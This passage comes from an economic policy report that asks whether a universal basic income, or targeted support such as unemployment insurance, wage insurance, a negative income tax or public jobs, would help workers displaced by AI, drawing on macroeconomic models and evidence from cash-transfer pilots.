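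The researchers model automation as a higher risk of losing work for a long time. In the 2021 version, about 3% of current workers aged 16 to 40 would normally lose work this way over the next 28 years. Raising that share to 30% increases adults' average gain from the UBI from 1.0% to 2.3%, but deepens the long-run loss from 9.1% to 13.1%. Adults value the protection more because they have already chosen their education and savings for a safer world. Later generations can prepare for the risk, but they must fund the UBI from the wages of fewer workers. In the revision, where adults also lose from the UBI, more job losses reduce the harm to them and increase the harm to those born later.

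A scenario in which more workers lose their jobs is closer to displacement by AI than a general fall in pay is. But the model leaves out AI's owners, so no new group earns the income those workers lost. The government therefore has to fund the UBI largely from a shrinking wage bill.

### Replacing existing benefits

A UBI can also harm poor households if it replaces help they already receive. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2019), an often-updated study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, models a UBI that replaces four kinds of American support: tax credits for low-paid workers, food assistance, cash aid for poor families and income support for poor retirees. Social Security remains in place, and a consumption tax covers any extra cost.

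| | Current benefits | Small UBI | $12,000 a year per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | 4.3% | 5.8% | 23.6% |
| Share of people in work | 78% | 90% | 72.6% |
| Change in output | | +13.6% | −7.8% |
| Average effect on a newborn | | +2.8% | +3.9% |
| Households without children | | +4.2% | +4.7% |
| Households with children | | −1.3% | −0.8% |

The small UBI costs the same as the old benefits. Output rises because people no longer lose support when they earn or save more, and because the payment is too small to live on. Suppose a government has ten households and gives $20,000 to the two poorest, split equally. If it divides the same money among all ten, each household gets $2,000, and the two poorest lose $8,000 each. Many people who lose this much support will look for work. They may not find any in an economy where AI has reduced the number of jobs, so a 12-point rise in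 employment is a poor guide to what would happen then.

Families with children lose even under the large plan because existing benefits give larger families more, whereas Luduvice's UBI pays every household the same. In their review, Hoynes and Rothstein raised the same concern about moving money towards working-age adults without children or disabilities. They also reported clear evidence, in a passage that Daruich and Fernández quote, that extra family income improves children's health and school results. Taking money from poor families could therefore harm the next generation as well as this one.

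The average gains depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the main case, Luduvice assumes that other public spending shrinks with the economy. If the government instead keeps that spending and its debt at their original levels, the large plan's gain falls from 3.9% to 0.4%. The small plan's gain turns into a 1.0% loss if people face no fixed cost of working, such as commuting.

### Why the models disagree

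The papers disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Benzell and colleagues compare a world with automation and a UBI to a world with neither, so the gains from automation can cover the cost. Daruich and Fernández, like Luduvice, compare the same economy with and without the UBI. By that standard, the 2021 scheme of Benzell and colleagues would also have losers.

The size of the payment alone does not explain whether people gain or lose. The full UBI in Daruich and Fernández's revision costs more than three times as much, relative to GDP, as the largest payment in Benzell and colleagues' scheme. But when Daruich and Fernández cut their UBI to $100 a year, adults still lose slightly and later generations still lose 0.3%.

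Daruich and Fernández look for the cause by holding parts of the economy fixed:

| Full UBI in the 2022 revision | Adults | People born in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything adjusts | −6.0% | −22.3% |
| Children's skills do not depend on parents' spending | −5.9% | −12.6% |
| Capital and interest rates stay fixed | +2.4% | −4.2% |
| Both | +2.7% | −0.8% |

Changes in capital make the largest difference to the results. If capital stays fixed, adults gain on average and more than four fifths of the long-run loss disappears. The researchers compare this case to an economy that can borrow and save abroad. Benzell and colleagues similarly assume that American firms can draw on savings from China and India when Americans save less. Much of the gap between the two models therefore reflects different assumptions about whether foreigners would keep supplying capital on good terms. Lost investment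 also caused most of the long-run damage in the Penn Wharton simulation of a deficit-funded UBI.

Foreign savings would be harder to attract if every rich country borrowed for a UBI at once, or if an AI boom had already pushed up the return on capital. Benzell and colleagues tested the favourable case, a small programme in one country during slow automation.

The choice of tax can also change the result. When Daruich and Fernández fund the UBI with a consumption tax instead of a wage tax, every generation gains on average. They attribute this to the tax change, because people would gain even more from the same switch without a UBI. The choice of tax explains only part of Luduvice's result, since the small plan produces a gain of about 3% whether the extra money comes from taxes on consumption, wages or investment income. That gain comes mostly from removing rules that discouraged people from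 working.

Unemployment may also matter. Luduvice reports that Rauh and Santos, whose model includes job search, find gains from a large UBI even with a tax on wages. But their UBI replaces unemployment insurance and every means-tested benefit, so someone who had just lost a well-paid job to AI could receive less than under the present system.

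## What have basic-income pilots found, and do they apply here?

Much of the disagreement between the models comes from different assumptions about what people do with money they have not earned. In pilots, researchers measure this directly by paying some people and comparing them with similar people who get little or nothing. Most pilots pay only people on low incomes, and Americans usually call these payments "guaranteed income" because they are not universal.

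### A thousand dollars a month for three years

Sam Altman helped finance the most informative American trial. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, and the project grew out of Altman's belief that AI might make some form of basic income necessary.

Two nonprofits enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in parts of Texas and Illinois that include Dallas and Chicago. The participants' household incomes averaged $29,900 in 2019. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups should come from the extra $950 a month.

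Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, last revised in January 2026, report these effects:

| | People receiving $50 | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Share in work | 63% | −4.1 points |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Own income per year, without the payments | $33,500 | −$1,800 |
| Household income per year, without the payments | $48,200 | About −$3,200 |
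| Measured spending per month | $4,169 | +$284 |

Partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did. For every extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, leaving it roughly $8,200 a year better off.

The size of the reduction in employment is uncertain. The estimate is 2.3 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 points in the records that employers file for unemployment insurance, which leave out most gig work. The 4.1-point estimate combines the two sources. Most of the reduction came from people leaving their main job, and few only dropped a second one.

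Participants spent most of the freed time on leisure. The trial offers little support to Scott Santens, whose objections to the layoff model appear earlier and who expects a dependable income to help people retrain, start businesses or hold out for better jobs. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in the number who started one or in the number who earned a degree. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, yet the jobs that followed were no better. The researchers can rule out an average pay gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

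Recipients were happier and less stressed in the first year. By the second year these gains had disappeared, as had an early improvement in mental health. Physical health did not improve, even in blood tests. Many American pilots last only a year, and a trial that short would have ended before the gains disappeared.

The payments reduced tax revenue only slightly, by about 4 cents for each dollar paid, because recipients earned less. Recipients were on low tax rates, so the loss would be larger if a universal payment led better-paid people to cut their hours by a similar amount.

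### Why smaller pilots point both ways

The Jain Family Institute's *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* collects three headlines that draw different conclusions from a single study. One says that cash left the poor worse off, another says that the results prove how much families need it, and the third calls the evidence incomplete.

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. The pilots paid a total of $481 million to nearly 41,000 people. Only 30 both chose recipients at random and published results on employment.

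Across those 30, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average. But individual results range from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20, and the average gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. In the four largest, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. When all 30 results are weighted by number of recipients, the average effect is a fall of about 0.4 points.

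Pilots this small can be expected to produce scattered results. The median pilot had 151 recipients and a comparison group of 175, which gives a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way. A true fall of 3 points could easily appear as a rise of 5. The margin widens when people stop answering surveys, and the average pilot lost 37% of its participants.

The best-known pilot, in Stockton, California, paid 131 people $500 a month for two years from February 2019, with 200 others for comparison, by Corinth and Mayhew's count. They estimate that the payments raised employment by 7 percentage points, or about nine people, which is within the margin of error. According to *Guaranteed Income*, by Destination: Home, a nonprofit that supports similar schemes, recipients also reported less hardship from swings in income, better mental and physical health, and more freedom to look for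 new work or study. The second year fell mostly in the pandemic, so the trial is a poor guide to an ordinary year.

The Los Angeles pilot was the largest, but it lost 55% of its original sample. OpenResearch's trial deserves more weight because 96% of participants answered the final survey and employers' records provided a check on their answers.

Pilots with no comparison group can appear to have much larger effects. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* reports that employment rose from 37% to 66% in a Seattle pilot and from 49% to 63% in Saint Paul. The organisation campaigns for these payments and helped to fund the Stockton pilot. People often join such schemes at a low point, and some would have found work anyway, so before-and-after figures include jobs that the cash did not produce.

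### Finland's unemployed and Germany's single workers

Finland ran the trial closest to the case of job losses from AI, because everyone in it was unemployed. In 2017 and 2018 Kela, the national benefits agency, paid €560 a month to 2,000 people aged 25 to 58. It chose them at random from those on basic unemployment benefit and made participation compulsory, so people keen to take part could not skew the sample.

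The €560 payment replaced a benefit of about the same size, so people who stayed unemployed had little more money than before. Those who found a job kept the payment on top of their wage. Recipients did not have to prove that they were looking for work.

*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found no significant change in days worked during the first year, even though the basic income let recipients keep much more money when they took a full-time job. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group. By then the government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the basic income. In a survey, recipients also rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group, but fewer than a third of recipients responded.

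The first-year result suggests that most of these people were out of work for reasons other than weak incentives, such as poor health, outdated skills or a lack of suitable vacancies. If AI reduced vacancies further, incentives would matter even less.

Germany's pilot paid people who were already getting by financially. From June 2021, the association Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, while researchers at DIW Berlin, an economic institute, followed them and a comparison group of about 1,580. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had after-tax incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month at the start.

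In the results published in 2025, recipients worked about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group. They were more likely to change jobs or take a course, and they saved a large part of the money. They also reported better mental health and more satisfaction with their lives.

The German pilot may have been too small to detect a reduction like the American one, which was 1.3 hours a week. If weekly hours typically vary by ten from one person to the next, a group of 122 gives a margin of error of nearly two hours.

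### Payments that last: Kenya and Alaska

One objection to all these trials is that people are unlikely to give up a career for three years of payments. GiveDirectly, the charity whose one-off grants in Kenya had little effect on local prices, also runs a longer trial there that tests this. It promised every adult in 44 villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages got the same monthly amount for only two years, those in 71 villages got roughly $500 at once, and 100 villages served as a comparison.

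Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) compared the villages after about two years. By then all three paid groups had received similar sums, so any difference between the two-year and 12-year villages came from expecting more money later. People promised 12 years of payments did not work less. They moved from wage labour into their own businesses, and started more businesses than people promised two years of payments. Many pooled their payments in savings clubs to raise a lump sum.

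This is good evidence that promising people payments for many years need not discourage work, at least where people have plans but too little money to carry them out. But a laid-off American accountant may have more trouble finding customers than raising money, particularly if those customers can use AI instead.

Alaska's yearly oil dividend comes closest to a real UBI. It began in 1982, goes to almost every resident, including children, and has no end date. But it is small. The 2019 dividend was $1,606, or about $134 a month.

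Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared employment in Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Feinberg and Kuehn, cited by Corinth and Mayhew, found a stronger response to the dividend. In their study, a 10% rise in income reduced the amount married women worked by up to 1.8%.

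Local spending could explain why total employment held up in Alaska. Each resident may want to work slightly less, but all of them have more to spend in shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. Jones and Marinescu found signs of this: employment fell in industries that sell outside the state but not in those that serve Alaskans. A pilot that pays a few hundred people across a large city captures almost none of this extra hiring. A national UBI might not lead to it either if shops and restaurants can use AI to serve the extra customers.

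### New results and the first payments for AI displacement

More than $65 million went into basic-income pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2019 and 2025, and at least 10,000 people received cash, according to an article on the Economic Security Project's site. The pilots restricted eligibility by income, housing, family, race or gender, so none was universal.

Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) interviews Eli Tan, one of the New York Times reporters who spent a year with people receiving about $1,300 a month from programmes that Google helped fund. Families took their children to an amusement park for the first time or ordered what they liked in a restaurant, which Tan calls "little things that really don't show up anywhere in economic data". His account is useful as description, but it has no comparison group and does not measure how the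 payments affected work.

Pilots can understate how much a universal basic income would help each recipient, because recipients share the money with relatives who receive no payments. One recipient in Santa Cruz was raising a toddler and attending community college. Within three months she was also supporting her mother and sister, who had moved in after a death in the family. Under a universal scheme, her mother and sister would have received their own payments.

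UC Davis researchers published a study in March 2026 of 76 mostly single-parent families in Yolo County, near Sacramento, who received an average of about $1,300 a month for two years. One parent described living in a motel instead of a car, and some families said they had learned to budget better. The families also received social services, so it is difficult to say whether the cash or the services helped.

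A Massachusetts pilot that ended in the autumn has the same problem. *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that everyone who began the year behind on rent had caught up by the end. But the 53 residents were also in a coaching programme meant to make them self-sufficient.

Better evidence may come from It All Adds Up, a Google-backed trial with Bay Area families who have experienced homelessness. New York University's Housing Solutions Lab is evaluating it over five years, according to *Google Gets Behind Guaranteed Income to Relieve Homelessness on Its Home Turf*. A pilot for gig workers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, made its last payments in December 2025. A full report is expected by the end of 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*.

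The AI Dividend, which two nonprofits launched in early 2026, gives $1,000 a month for a year to workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) objects that this is not a basic income, since it goes only to selected people. The organisers planned for 25 to 50 recipients and started with $300,000, enough for 25. They hoped to persuade AI companies to contribute more.

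The AI Dividend is too small to measure whether the payments affect recipients' chances of finding work. Even a comparison of 50 recipients with 50 similar workers who received no payments would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for the difference in employment. The program can still help recipients and provide detailed accounts of what displacement is like.

The Economic Security Project argues that cash helps most when people's lives are disrupted, and that broad averages hide this. It cites a 41% reduction in parole violations among people leaving prison, and a fall in homelessness from 13% to 1% among young people leaving foster care in New York. A layoff is also a disruption, so displaced workers might benefit more than OpenResearch's participants did. But many office workers have savings or severance pay, so they are less likely to need $1,000 a month to keep their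 homes.

### Why the findings differ

| Place or trial | Who received money | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | 1,000 low-income adults | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Employment down 4.1 points |
| Los Angeles | 3,202 low-income adults | $1,000 a month | 1 year | Employment down 4 points |
| Compton, California | 695 low-income households | About $450 a month | 2 years | Employment down 5 points |
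| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 residents | Up to $400 a month | 9 months | None |
| Stockton | 131 residents | $500 a month | 2 years | Up 7 points, within the margin of error |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month, replacing a benefit | 2 years | None in the first year |
| Germany | 122 single people | €1,200 a month | 3 years | No change in hours |
| Kenya | Every adult in 44 villages | About $22.50 a month | 12 years | No fall in total work |
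| Alaska | Nearly every resident | $1,606 in 2019 | Permanent | More part-time work, no change in employment |

Poverty explains part of the pattern. A little cash can help people in a Kenyan village work more by buying tools or stock, while in a rich country it mostly makes work less urgent. This second effect seems to grow with income. Vivalt and colleagues found that earnings fell more among participants who began above the poverty line than among those who began below it. A study cited by Corinth and Mayhew found that American lottery winners, who are better off still, earn 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income.

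Results also depend on how long a pilot runs. In the OpenResearch trial, the effects on work grew over three years while the gains in wellbeing disappeared. Chelsea's nine months may have been too short for people to change their working lives. Length may not be the full explanation, because work fell within about a year in the Los Angeles pilot, and the Chelsea payments were also much smaller.

The rules on other benefits can completely change a pilot's results. In the American income experiments of the 1970s, the payment shrank as people earned more, so recipients had two reasons to work less. They already had some money, and each extra hour of work brought in less. A true UBI has only the first effect. Finland's trial removed most of the second effect without making unemployed people richer, and employment barely changed.

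OpenResearch designed its trial to keep participants from losing other benefits when they received the payments. Vivalt and colleagues explain that the trial excluded people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing, and that Illinois passed a law letting participants keep food assistance and several other benefits. A national UBI that replaced such programmes, like the one in Luduvice's model, would leave many poor families with a far smaller net gain than the participants had.

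### What pilots can tell the models

The spending results help show how much demand a payment would create. Participants in the OpenResearch trial reported spending only about 30 cents of each extra dollar, but people forget purchases when they fill in surveys. Corrected for this, Vivalt and colleagues' figures suggest that participants spent 59 to 75 cents on goods and services. That range includes the 70 cents assumed in the Levy model and in the earlier calculation of how large a deficit-funded UBI the economy's spare capacity could absorb.

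But these were young people with low incomes. The Germans, who were better off, saved much more, and in Compton household spending fell. A universal payment also goes to people who don't urgently need it. The average for a whole country would therefore probably be lower than 59 to 75 cents, and the same borrowing would replace less of the lost demand.

Pilot results can also be used to check Penn Wharton's forecast. In its outside-money case, a permanent $500 a month for every adult reduces hours of work by 5.9% by 2032. OpenResearch's pilot paid twice as much, raising recipients' household income by 40%, and their hours fell by about 4%.

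Participants in OpenResearch's three-year trial spent nearly all of the money as it arrived, whereas the model predicts that they would save about 90% of it and raise their spending by only about $95 a month. The model also implies that people would respond differently to a permanent payment, because it would make them much richer over their lives. Someone who receives $500 a month passes the trial's total of $36,000 after six years and then keeps receiving payments. But if people treat each month's payment as that month's income, they may respond to three years of payments much as they would to a lifetime of them. The trial would then be a better guide to a permanent scheme than the model implies.

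American pilots are a poor guide to slower changes because none has lasted long enough to show them. Over 20 years of basic income, teenagers might choose different courses, employers might redesign jobs, and not working might become more respectable.

### Does it matter if people work less?

When jobs are scarce, people who quit because of a UBI free up jobs for others. The OpenResearch result, a fall in employment of 4.1 percentage points, suggests that two or three of the 60 workers in the hundred-adult economy would stop working.

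If AI had already removed six of the 60 jobs, those departures would cut the number of unemployed people from six to three or four without reducing output. People leaving work counts against basic income in a full-employment economy, but when jobs are scarce, it frees them for the people who want them most.

Displaced workers can fill the jobs that people leave because of a basic income only if they are able to do them. In the OpenResearch trial, the estimated reductions in work were larger among people in their twenties and those without a degree. A redundant lawyer could take over a warehouse shift, at a fraction of their old salary, but could not replace a nurse. Employers might also automate a job when someone resigns, in which case the UBI would speed up displacement.

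Lower earnings still affect the government's budget. If someone leaves a job and nobody else fills it, the government loses the tax on those wages. A government already borrowing to pay for the UBI must then borrow a little more.

### What a pilot leaves out

A pilot is like a small version of Penn Wharton's outside-money case, because the people who receive the cash never have to repay it. Every household in a pilot could therefore gain from a policy that would harm the average household if the government borrowed to pay for it nationwide.

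OpenResearch spent about $12 million a year on its larger payments. Giving every American $1,000 a month would cost about 300,000 times as much. The trial was far too small to change rents in Chicago or the interest rate on Treasury bonds, and nobody's taxes rose to fund it, so it provides no evidence on these effects.

Pilots also leave out the people whose taxes would fund the payments. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by researchers who evaluated the German pilot, notes that when progressive income taxes fund a UBI, only people with low incomes gain on balance. Borrowing delays those taxes, but people who expect them may start to save or work differently before they rise. No trial has combined payments with a credible promise of higher taxes in ten years.

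The pilots differ most from the AI case in the state of the labour market. US unemployment was falling for most of the OpenResearch trial and pay for low-income workers was rising quickly, so a participant who quit could expect to find another job. Corinth and Mayhew warn that results from the pandemic and its aftermath may not apply to normal times, let alone to an economy that AI has transformed.

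The participants were also unlike many of the workers whom AI threatens. Their individual incomes averaged about $21,000 when they joined, so the $12,000 a year equalled more than half their income. The trial measured the effects of raising poor people's incomes, whereas a professional who lost their job to AI would have much less income than before, even with the payment.

### A better test

A more useful trial would begin with people who had just lost work that AI now does. State unemployment insurance records, which show past employers and earnings, could help researchers find them. The California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* says that very little is known about how well unemployment insurance would cope with AI job losses, and that the people affected may be better educated than the usual claimants.

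To have a good chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point change in the employment rate, a trial would need about 2,450 people receiving payments and as many in a comparison group. Paying the recipients $1,000 a month for three years would cost $88 million. Researchers could promise some recipients payments for ten years, as in Kenya, to see whether they retrained or stopped looking for work. Surveys should continue for several years after the three-year payments end.

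To learn who takes the jobs that recipients leave, researchers would have to pay every adult in some towns and compare those towns with similar ones that got nothing, because following individuals would not show this. They would include towns with many vacancies and towns where AI had caused heavy layoffs. When a recipient resigned, they would record whether the employer hired a displaced worker, left the post empty or automated it. They would also track rents, shop prices and whether local firms met the extra demand with people or machines.

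Paying $1,000 a month to every adult in ten towns of 20,000 adults each would cost $2.4 billion a year. That is expensive for an experiment but less than 0.01% of US GDP, too little to move national interest rates. Economists would still have to use models to estimate the effects of the borrowing, but they could replace some of the models' assumptions about hiring and spending with measurements.

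## Would help aimed at displaced workers do better?

A government that wants to replace lost wages can limit payments to the people who lost them. Unemployment insurance already does this for people who lose a job through no fault of their own and are looking for another. American states typically pay about half of a worker's old wage, up to a cap, for up to 26 weeks. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* notes that benefits "vary dramatically by state". In 2025, Florida paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, so someone who had lost a $60,000 salary could collect $3,300. In Massachusetts, the same person could collect about $15,000. Payments from a UBI of $1,000 a month would overtake the Florida total in the fourth month, but the Massachusetts total only after 15 months.

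In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) calls American support for people without jobs "especially stingy". He proposes that labour unions run a more generous system, along with retraining.

Many Americans get health insurance through their employer, which the economist Edwards (2026) considers the main obstacle to long-term support. Neither unemployment benefits nor a UBI would solve this problem. People who keep that insurance after a layoff have to pay the employer's share as well as their own. In 2025, the average family plan from an employer cost about $27,000, more than twice a UBI of $12,000 a year.

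### Insured wages, a negative income tax and public jobs

Wage insurance tops up the earnings of people whose new job pays less than their old one, usually for a limited time. If a worker goes from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one and the scheme covers half the difference, the worker gets an extra $10,000 a year.

A negative income tax, which Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s, tops up low incomes whatever the reason for them. If *G* is the payment to someone with no income, *Y* is the person's income and *t* is the rate at which the payment shrinks, then

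$$\text{payment} = G - tY$$

With *G* at $12,000 and *t* at 50%, someone who earns $10,000 receives a payment of $7,000, and payments stop at an income of $24,000. Many versions count the whole household's income, and most measure income over a full year. Someone who loses a $60,000 job at the end of August has already earned $40,000 that year, so an annual scheme might pay them nothing until the following year.

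A government can also hire people itself. Edwards suggests letting workers choose a public job, perhaps in the national service programme AmeriCorps or with the Census, instead of unemployment benefits. Representative Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee that would pay at least $25 an hour in locally run jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Full-time work at that rate pays $52,000 a year.

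The table applies each policy to someone who has lost a $60,000 job and could take another at $40,000. It leaves out ordinary taxes and assumes a full year of unemployment benefits at half pay.

| Policy | Who gets money | Income without the new job | Income with it | Gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI of $12,000 | Everyone | $12,000 | $52,000 | $40,000 |
| Unemployment insurance | Laid-off workers looking for a job | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
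| Wage insurance | Laid-off workers whose new job pays less | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Negative income tax | Anyone with an income below $24,000 | $12,000 | $40,000 | $28,000 |
| Public job at $25 an hour | Anyone who takes one | $52,000 | $40,000 | −$12,000 |

Unemployment insurance replaces half the lost salary, but it takes away most of the reward for accepting a worse job. Adding wage insurance would double that reward, from $10,000 to $20,000. The negative income tax, like the UBI, replaces only a fifth of the lost salary.

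The public job replaces 87%, which makes it hard to leave. In May 2024, half of American jobs paid less than about $24 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many people would therefore leave private employers for a guaranteed $25 an hour unless those employers raised pay, and higher pay would give employers another reason to automate.

A UBI produces the same incomes as this negative income tax if the government also takes half of each person's first $24,000 of earnings in tax. Someone who earns $10,000 would get $12,000 and pay $5,000 in tax, leaving $17,000, the same as under the negative income tax. With a deficit-funded UBI nobody pays that tax, so the government also borrows to pay people who have lost nothing.

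### How the cost grows with job losses

In the example of a hundred adults, the cost of the UBI is fixed. The other policies start out cheaper and become more expensive as layoffs spread:

| Annual cost | 6 jobs lost | 15 jobs lost | 30 jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Unemployment insurance | $180,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| Wage insurance | $60,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
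| Negative income tax | $552,000 | $660,000 | $840,000 |
| Public jobs, wages only | $312,000 | $780,000 | $1.56 million |

Wage insurance looks cheap partly because its row assumes everyone finds a $40,000 job, while the other rows assume nobody does. The negative income tax costs $552,000 at the start because it also supports the 40 adults who had no wage before AI arrived. It would cost less if it counted their partners' income. The last row assumes only laid-off workers take the public jobs, and it leaves out the cost of managing those workers and the value of what they produce.

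Time limits matter as much as the number of layoffs. Suppose six more people lose their jobs each year and none finds another. Paying them half their former wages indefinitely would cost more than the UBI from the seventh year. A two-year limit would cap the cost at $360,000 a year, but by the seventh year 30 of the 42 people without work would be getting nothing. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* expects uneven effects, however, and prefers targeted programmes that can adapt.

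Targeted support looks affordable for the United States even if job losses are large. In the most severe scenario from Dynan and colleagues, about 10 million people permanently lose their jobs. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost $300 billion, or 0.9% of GDP. Giving them public jobs at $25 an hour would cost 1.6% of GDP in wages, about as much as the budget would gain from faster growth in an average year of that scenario. A $15,000 UBI would cost 16% of GDP. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* also argues that insurance is affordable, and sets out a costed scheme to protect workers from AI's disruption of the labour market.

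Borrowing suits this kind of support better than it suits a permanent UBI. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically in such a year and falls as people find work. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, tying support to job loss also reduces excess automation, because each layoff then reduces other firms' sales by less.

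### What happened when the United States insured wages

The best American evidence on wage insurance comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over. Under the usual terms, it paid them half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year.

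In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the age limit as a natural experiment. Workers who lost a job at 50 could get the insurance, while similar workers who lost one at 49 could not. The researchers followed people on either side of the limit through Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run, and they earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time out of work. The researchers also calculate that the insurance paid for itself.

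This is much stronger evidence about what happens after a layoff than most of the income pilots offer. But the workers were around 50, and other employers still had jobs to fill. If AI leaves too few vacancies, wage insurance may help one applicant get a job that another would have taken. Comparing people aged 49 and 50 would count the first applicant's gain but could miss the second's loss.

AI Frontiers also calls the evidence on wage insurance promising, but its example is Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which works differently. It covers part of the pay that employees lose when a firm cuts their hours instead of laying them off. It helped Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis, when firms expected their customers to return. If AI has permanently taken over the work, the same subsidy only postpones the layoff.

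Trade Adjustment Assistance as a whole has a poor reputation. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* cites Jacob Leibenluft's work on why past trade assistance failed displaced workers. The lessons are that help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers make their own choices.

### Proving that AI took the job

A scheme could save money by covering only people who lost work to AI, but someone would have to determine whether AI caused each job loss. Under the trade programme, the Labor Department investigated each group of layoffs to decide whether imports or moving work abroad had contributed. Tracing layoffs to AI may be harder, because there are customs records for imports but no equivalent for AI use.

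Suppose a translation agency lays off three workers. The first worker translated manuals, which the agency now does with AI. The second served a client that now uses AI instead of the agency. The third was laid off because sales fell, and when sales recovered, the agency bought software instead of rehiring her. All three lost their jobs to AI, but on the day of the layoffs, the agency's own records would show this only for the first.

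Employers would also have reason to adjust how they explain layoffs. Many would blame AI if doing so brought departing staff extra money at no cost to the firm, but few would if it triggered an automation tax.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids the problem by calling for better support for workers who lose a job "for any reason". This would be faster, and also fairer, because a laid-off translator has the same bills whatever the cause. It would also cover far more people. American employers laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2025, but attributed only 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. For now, almost all the money would go to people whose employers had not blamed AI. But most of them would find work again fairly soon, and the cost would rise only if many did not.

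### Two assessments from Google DeepMind

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay by Google DeepMind economists for the company's DeepMind Institute, compares eleven such policies on four criteria. These are whether a policy gives people agency and democratic power, protects their welfare, would work across different economic futures, and could be implemented by a government.

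These criteria can conflict. Longer unemployment insurance is easy to introduce because the offices and wage records already exist, but it would work poorly if few jobs remained. A UBI would work better in that case but is much harder to pay for today. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each criterion gets, which is a political judgement as much as an economic one.

A separate research paper from the company, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 labour, welfare and tax policies. It considers conditions ranging from mild disruption, in which people are briefly between jobs, to a theoretical economy with no human labour. It uses an automated evaluation by multiple AI agents instead of a panel of experts. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

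A least-regret policy never turns out much worse than the best alternative. The cost table above helps explain why a negative income tax might qualify. It is cheaper than a UBI while most people have wages, and if all 60 workers lost their jobs, it would pay all hundred adults $12,000, the same as the UBI, without any new law. But it replaces so little of a lost salary that a laid-off worker would still need unemployment insurance during the first year or two.

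An automated evaluation can apply the same test to every policy in every scenario, which would take a panel of economists a long time. But if the agents share training data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. An automated evaluation also cannot measure how laid-off people respond to a payment, so field trials would be more convincing. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has committed $200 million to a fund for policy trials and evaluations, enough to pay for two of the $88 million trials described in the previous section.

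### What money cannot replace

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam and colleagues tested whether people value work apart from the pay. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same weekly amount in cash without working, or neither. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash alone. Of those given work, 66% were willing to continue without pay.

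Because the income was the same, the difference must come from the work itself. But people in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill the day, so the benefit may well be smaller for people who have more to do outside work.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who live without ordinary jobs, or could. Involuntary job loss harms life satisfaction and health more than the lost income can explain, and the harm grows over time. Most lottery winners keep working. But retirees are generally content if they chose to retire. Unemployed people can even become happier when they reach retirement age, although neither their income nor their daily routine has changed.

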